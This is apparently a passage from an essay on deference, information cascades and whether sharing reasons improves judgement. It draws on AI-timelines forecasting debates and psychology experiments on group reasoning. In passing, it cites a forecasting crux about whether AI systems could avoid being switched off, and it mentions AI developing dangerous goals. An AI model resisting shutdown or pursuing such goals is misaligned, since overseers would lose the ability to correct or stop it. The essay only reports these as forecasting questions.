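An *information cascade* occurs when many people copy one another's conclusions like this, so that their agreement provides little independent evidence. One EA Forum user described a similar case from 2018, when more than a dozen people told the user that AI would soon reach a certain capability. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. The user asked a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the people repeating his prediction had added almost no evidence for it, and they would all have been wrong if he had been.

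### Saying whom one defers to

The user told this story in a comment on Clarke (2022), *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. Clarke suspected that few people who quoted AI timelines had worked them out themselves, and that everything the community knew about timelines might come from the same ten or so people. Members would then become too confident, because they took each repetition of the same views for new evidence.

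Clarke advises people to ask others how they arrived at their timelines, and to explain their own without being asked. For example, a person might say that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Ajeya Cotra's framework and got 2030, but don't know whether they accept all its assumptions. Cotra had estimated when AI would arrive partly by comparing the computing power it needs with that of biological brains. A listener who has already taken Cotra's forecast into account then knows that only the speaker's own numbers are new. People who simply trust Cotra, or who have no idea whom to trust, can say so.

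Clarke also ran a survey, reported in Clarke and McCaffary (2023), *Deference on AI timelines*. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong named, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were "myself", meaning the respondent's independent impression, and Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any answer below them. Next were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Giving three points to a first choice, two to a second and one to a third changed the order slightly but not the overall picture.

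Some of these sources overlap. Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Cotra's framework, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments, and named it "Open Philanthropy" after the grant-making organisation. Yudkowsky and his institute, MIRI, formed a second cluster, and Kokotajlo formed a third on his own. A respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano may have felt they were consulting three authorities, but got much less than three independent opinions.

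The respondents chose to take part, so they may not have been typical even of the two forums' users. They didn't say how much weight they gave each person, and they may have differed in what they counted as deferring rather than having their own view. One commenter thought people might call themselves independent because it sounds better, and suggested the title "Who do people claim to defer to?" The survey took place before ChatGPT came out, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

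In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Tsvi complained that the apparent consensus on AI arriving within a decade was partly an illusion, because so many people were repeating it on trust. He would rather they said "Alice and Bob say so", because he could then criticise Alice's argument. He criticised himself for the same habit. When people asked in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, he gave a long technical justification, and he now wishes he had said he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was. Wei Dai, another longtime LessWrong writer, questioned whether people who were spending their careers on AI risk should have deferred to Yudkowsky at all. Tsvi agreed that they had deferred too much, but because nobody can investigate everything, he wanted to make the remaining deference less harmful.

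*Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, describes how hard it is even to choose whom to defer to. The writer had half-jokingly considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die and planning a career around whichever came up. Any less random choice needs some judgement about forecasting, such as whether to trust the heads of AI companies for their inside information or forecasters for their past accuracy. The writer concluded that people should defer "mindfully", which includes thinking about the arguments themselves, and that learning enough to do so doesn't take very long.

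### Arguments that work as testimony

Emrik had raised a difficulty with this in the comments on Clarke's post. When a trusted person says that AI is a certain number of years away for various technical reasons, listeners may think the reasons persuaded them, when in fact the reasons gave them an excuse to trust the speaker. Emrik thinks what people take for gears-level evidence is "nearly always disguised testimonial evidence", at least to some degree.

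Replying to a different commenter, Clarke said that adopting a good idea isn't deference, which fits the basketball fan's response to Taylor's case for defence. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't help people tell which one they are doing. Suppose someone expects human-level AI in 2050, hears an argument from an expert they admire and moves to 2035. They could ask how far they would have moved if the same argument had come from an anonymous comment. If they would have moved only to 2045, the argument accounts for five of the fifteen years and the expert's reputation for ten. Deferring to the expert for those ten years may well be justified, but they belong in the all-things-considered belief and not in the impression.

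Emrik also asks whether the speaker would have mentioned the counterarguments. Suppose there are five good arguments for early dates and five for late ones, and a listener hears only the five for early dates. The listener could judge each of them perfectly, defer to nobody and still get a badly skewed impression. Asking for the best argument on the other side helps, and so does asking who else has been making the same case.

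"Nearly always" is too strong for arguments whose parts the listener can check. Anyone can look through past IMO papers, as Christiano did, instead of relying on his description of them. Emrik's warning applies more strongly to claims such as "current methods lack a key insight", which most listeners cannot test.

### Forecasts with labels in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, publishes a mathematical model of AI progress that visitors to its website can run with their own inputs. The group reports the model's dates separately from each forecaster's overall view. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, Lifland's date for an "Automated Coder" was about a year and a half later than the model's. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human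 software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His date for an AI that at least matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, which left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

The labels didn't prevent confusion. Several newspapers compared the single most likely year in the group's 2025 forecast with a date from the new model, as if both were the same kind of estimate. Some also attributed the website's default dates to Kokotajlo, although they came from Lifland's inputs. The group admitted that it hadn't displayed all the relevant numbers prominently, and it changed the default to Kokotajlo's.

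Lifland's adjustments also show that a third number can fall between a model's output and an all-things-considered belief. People can doubt their own model because it leaves something out, without giving any weight to what others think. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* had distinguished a person's overall private judgement from a belief that also counts the views of their peers. The group's overall forecasts can include both kinds of adjustment, so readers need the explanations as well as the numbers.

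Publishing the model let others find weak points that they could not have found in a bare forecast of 2028. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) noted that one input, whether the length of task that AI can complete is growing faster than exponentially, could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR, which evaluates AI systems, thought that estimates of how much AI speeds up work would give a narrower range. In August the AI Futures Project acknowledged the same weakness and made the speed-up of programmers its preferred measure.

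The group also labels opinions it has borrowed. In April its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automated AI research sooner than the group did. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described a calculation in which one input was partly borrowed. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The extra speed (the factor minus one) would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. His reading of surveys at Anthropic suggested that it was doubling about every three and a half months, but he used five months, partly deferring to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. The calculation gives about 21 months with the five-month figure and about 15 with the shorter one. Because Kokotajlo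 explained why he used five months, readers can redo the calculation without the deference and see that it adds about half a year.

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of forecasting the Automated Coder gave nearly the same answer, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the update acknowledges that its authors may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method.

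By 10 November, everyone in the group expected that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. They explained that METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR had also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Someone who hears "2027" from several members of the group is therefore hearing conclusions based on much the same evidence, and would learn more by examining METR's estimate than by asking another member.

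## Whether exchanging reasons improves judgement

Pace's norm assumes that people judge better after hearing each other's reasons than after hearing only each other's conclusions. To test this directly, researchers would randomly assign people to groups that share only answers or groups that share both answers and reasons, give all groups the same amount of time, and score the final answers for accuracy. None of the researchers below set out to test the LessWrong norm or taught anyone to follow it, but two teams made something close to this comparison. The benefit they found depended on whether people could recognise a right answer once someone had explained it.

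### Problems with a recognisable answer

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people confidently say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Many people who get this wrong on their own can easily check the right answer once they hear the explanation.

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (*Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, 2017) gave this problem and a logic puzzle to 226 psychology students in 12 groups of about 19. The students first worked alone. Then six groups discussed their answers with their neighbours, while the other six could only look at their neighbours' answers. In the groups that talked, the right answer spread quickly, even when only 2 students out of 14 had it at first. Students who only saw answers improved no faster than they had while working alone. In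 one discussion group, nobody had the right answer beforehand, and nobody found it during the discussion.

In the logic puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at John, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that there is no way to tell.

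In an online experiment, Claidière and colleagues told some people who had got this problem wrong that 45 out of 50 earlier participants had answered "yes". None of them changed their mind. When others also read an argument for each answer, 62% switched to "yes". When told instead that only 5 out of 50 had answered "yes", 47% still switched after reading the arguments.

People were more willing to trust the experimenters. When the experimenters announced the right answer without an argument, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it, and adding an argument raised this to 78%. But only 7 of the 22 people who accepted the answer without an argument could then give a complete argument for it, compared with 25 of the 40 who had read one. The other 15 of those 22 had a correct answer that nothing in their own model supported, which is the position Pace complains about.

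Some participants read only a fragment of an argument, such as the remark that Linda's marital status made no difference. The fragment convinced 22% of those who had been wrong, compared with 50% for a complete argument. But 18 of the 26 people it convinced then wrote out the missing steps themselves. This resembles Valentine's third test for gears, whether someone who has lost one part of a model can work it out from the rest.

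Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested whether people who know the answer win over their group simply by sounding sure. They gave 42 students printed arguments with no sign of how confident the writer had been. Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of 40 cases after reading an argument for the right one, while students with the right answer switched in 0 of 35 after reading an argument for a wrong one.

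They then had 98 Swiss students solve the puzzle about Linda, first alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups in which at least one member had started with the right answer adopted it, although in four of them somebody else was the most confident. (The researchers left out one group that had followed the logic but objected that a widower might count as neither married nor unmarried.)

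Correct answers prevailed less reliably among 151 French ten-year-olds. On two arithmetic problems, the right answer prevailed in 14 of the 15 groups where at least one child had it. On a third, about a stamp collector's deals, it prevailed in only 8 of 13, and the most confident child often convinced the others of a wrong answer. The children who solved it had added and subtracted the deals correctly and could say so, but this didn't always persuade their groups.

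### Explanations from people who may be wrong

Outside such puzzles, a listener often can't tell whether the person explaining is right. Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024), in *Explanations*, asked 466 people 15 questions about finance, such as whether actively managed funds earn more after fees than funds that track the market. Each person recorded the reasoning behind their answers, usually in less than half a minute. They could earn a bonus if a listener answered correctly, so they had no reason to mislead anyone. Another 1,103 people answered the same questions, then answered again after learning what one speaker had chosen and, in most cases, hearing the explanation.

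Seeing only the speaker's choice raised listeners' accuracy from 55.4% to 59.5%. Hearing the explanation as well raised it from 55.2% to 62.7%, almost twice the gain. All of the extra gain came from listeners who started with a wrong answer and met a speaker with the right one. Of these listeners, 56% switched when they heard an explanation, compared with 43% when they saw only the choice. Listeners who started with the right answer and met a speaker with a wrong one switched about 23% of the time, with or without an explanation.

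In a further experiment, listeners saw the speaker's choice and a score for how confident the speaker was. The score made no significant difference to how often listeners switched. This is good evidence for Pace's slogan, since a choice with a confidence score is much the same as a bare probability, and listeners learned less from it than from half a minute of reasoning.

The explanations for right answers were also better. When a listener could have learned something, 56% of the explanations they heard contained a sound argument, compared with 5% when the listener was right and the speaker was wrong. But detailed, well-organised explanations were also more convincing, whichever answer they supported. The most common reason for wrongly preferring active funds was that their managers can react quickly to changes in the market. This explanation gives a plausible mechanism, and it raised the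 share of listeners who switched to the wrong answer by more than 20 percentage points. Graeber and colleagues note that conspiracy theories can be very detailed too, so detail may be a poor sign of truth where speakers want a particular conclusion to be true. That is also a reason to be suspicious of elaborate stories about how AI will develop.

In 2024, Graeber, Roth and Schesch wrote that explanations "strongly" improve accuracy. In their 2026 revision, they changed "strongly" to "somewhat", but still found that explanations spread truths without curbing falsehoods.

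### Estimates by small groups

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 5,180 people at a live event answered eight numerical questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People can give reasons for their guesses on such questions, but they are unlikely to recognise the right answer when they hear it. After everyone had guessed alone, groups of five discussed four of the questions for a minute each and agreed on an answer. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first guesses. A second chance to think explains little of the improvement, because on the four questions that nobody discussed, averaging people's second guesses reduced the error by less than 3%.

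The advantage, however, appeared only with three or more groups. A single group did no better than the average of five people's first guesses, and two groups did no better than the average of ten. Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together and moved the groups' estimates further apart. As the earlier examples of double counting suggest, five people who have talked no longer provide five independent opinions, but separate groups remain independent. An organiser who wants an estimate from 20 people might therefore do well to split them into four groups and average the results, although Navajas and colleagues didn't compare this with one discussion among all 20.

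They also had no groups that exchanged numbers without reasons. Instead, they simulated seven simple ways of combining the first guesses, such as taking the median or giving more weight to confident people, and the real groups were more accurate than all seven. In a laboratory experiment, 100 more people rated how their groups had reached agreement. They rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" highest, at 7.7 out of 10. People don't always know how they reached a decision, so these ratings are weaker evidence for the value of reasons than the results from the silent groups in Lyon.

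### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

The arguments that prompted Pace's posts concern events that may be decades away. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger from AI. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the project as a test of the limits of *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents investigate their disagreement together. The 11 sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, and the 11 concerned participants were specialists. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours reading, writing and talking by video, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

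Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this change came from the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

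The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR would find that AI systems could act autonomously in certain ways, such as avoiding being switched off. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points. Most of their disagreement was about later events. They differed over how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

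The two groups disagreed partly because they started from different places. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans reached their continents. But when the Institute asked about the chance of extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. They agreed more than a reader could tell from the 0.12% and 20% alone.

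The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so they reached the understanding Pace wants people to have before they agree. They also avoided false consensus. But Pace also expects people to incorporate the other person's model into their own and derive a new estimate, and the groups' estimates hardly changed. Perhaps each side understood the other's arguments and found them weak, or perhaps their estimates rested on intuitions that neither side could put into words, as Kulveit would suspect. The project can't show whether exchanging reasons works better than exchanging conclusions alone, because no comparison group spent eight weeks exchanging only numbers, and nobody can score the forecasts yet.

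According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion helps when people share an incentive to get the answer right but disagree. The 22 participants disagreed, but unlike the students with the bat and ball, they had no way to demonstrate who was right.

The Institute had seen the same thing in a larger tournament in 2022, when specialists and superforecasters argued for four months without changing each other's views much. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Their records so far give an outsider little basis for deciding which group to believe about 2100. According to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential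 risk forecasting tournament?*, the questions that resolve in 2030 should show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on the long-term risks.

Scientists who collaborate with their rivals on research report more change in their beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. One person in the last group said that each theory had "evolved a bit". Such a change improves both sides' models but wouldn't show up in a survey of their conclusions.

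### How sharing models can make people surer and no wiser

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2022), in *Shared Models in Networks, Organizations, and Groups*, give a theoretical reason to expect exchanges of models to go wrong. They assume that everyone has the same data, hears various explanations of it, and adopts whichever one makes the data least surprising given what they already believed.

In their example, right-leaning voters think before an election that each side has a 50% chance of winning, and that if the left wins, there is a 75% chance that it cheated. So they give a fair left-wing victory a probability of 12.5% and an unfair one 37.5%. The left then wins, and officials find no evidence of fraud. The voters' conclusion depends on how good they think officials are at finding fraud. The middle row below is an added illustration.

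| Explanation of the missing evidence | Probability of what happened | Chance that the election was fair |
|---|---|---|
| Officials always find fraud | 12.5% | 100% |
| Officials miss a third of frauds | 12.5% + 12.5% = 25% | 50% |
| Officials never find fraud by the left | 12.5% + 37.5% = 50% | 25% |

The last explanation fits four times as well as the first, so everyone adopts it once it is shared. They now believe there is a 25% chance that the left won fairly, the same as before the count. Some of them had started with the correct explanation and abandoned it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam call the increase in fit "hardening" and the return to the original belief "muting". The two occur together because an explanation that makes the data unsurprising also gives people no reason to change their minds.

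Hearing from the other side doesn't necessarily help. People who have collected many explanations from their own circle have usually found one that fits the evidence very well, so the one or two they hear from outside seem weak by comparison. This might partly explain why the sceptical and concerned forecasters changed their views so little, though the theory wasn't tested on them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam found a similar pattern on a social network for investors. Investors who had been optimistic about a company became less so after it announced disappointing earnings, but soon returned to their old view.

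Pace's advice avoids part of the problem. The voters in the theory treat every explanation as equally plausible until they see how well it fits. Suppose instead that a voter had thought before the election that officials who always find fraud were nine times as likely as officials who never find it when the left wins. The second explanation fits four times as well, so the odds fall from 9:1 to 9:4. The voter would then give about 69% to the first explanation, under which the election was certainly fair, and 31% to the second, under which the chance is 25%, making the election 77% likely to have been fair overall. Pace recommends working a new model into everything else one knows, which should have this effect because the voter would also ask whether officials had ever caught the left cheating before.

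The theory also leaves out private information, which is much of what people exchange when they share models. In an earlier draft, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) contrast it with theories in which people pass on private information. Those theories tend to predict that groups will reach a consensus and use their information fairly well. Ann and Bob were exchanging private information, since she knew about the permit and he knew about the money.

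Arguments about AI timelines are more like the election example, because most participants have read the same news. Suppose someone who expects human-level AI in 2060 sees a system do something they hadn't expected before 2040. Their friends suggest that the test was too easy, or that the system had seen similar problems in training. Either may be true, but if the friends can always find such an explanation, the forecast will stay at 2060 whatever happens. Pace's advice to make a prediction before hearing other people's views helps if the prediction includes what would count as a surprise. Someone who wrote down last year that this test was hard can't so easily decide now that it was too easy.
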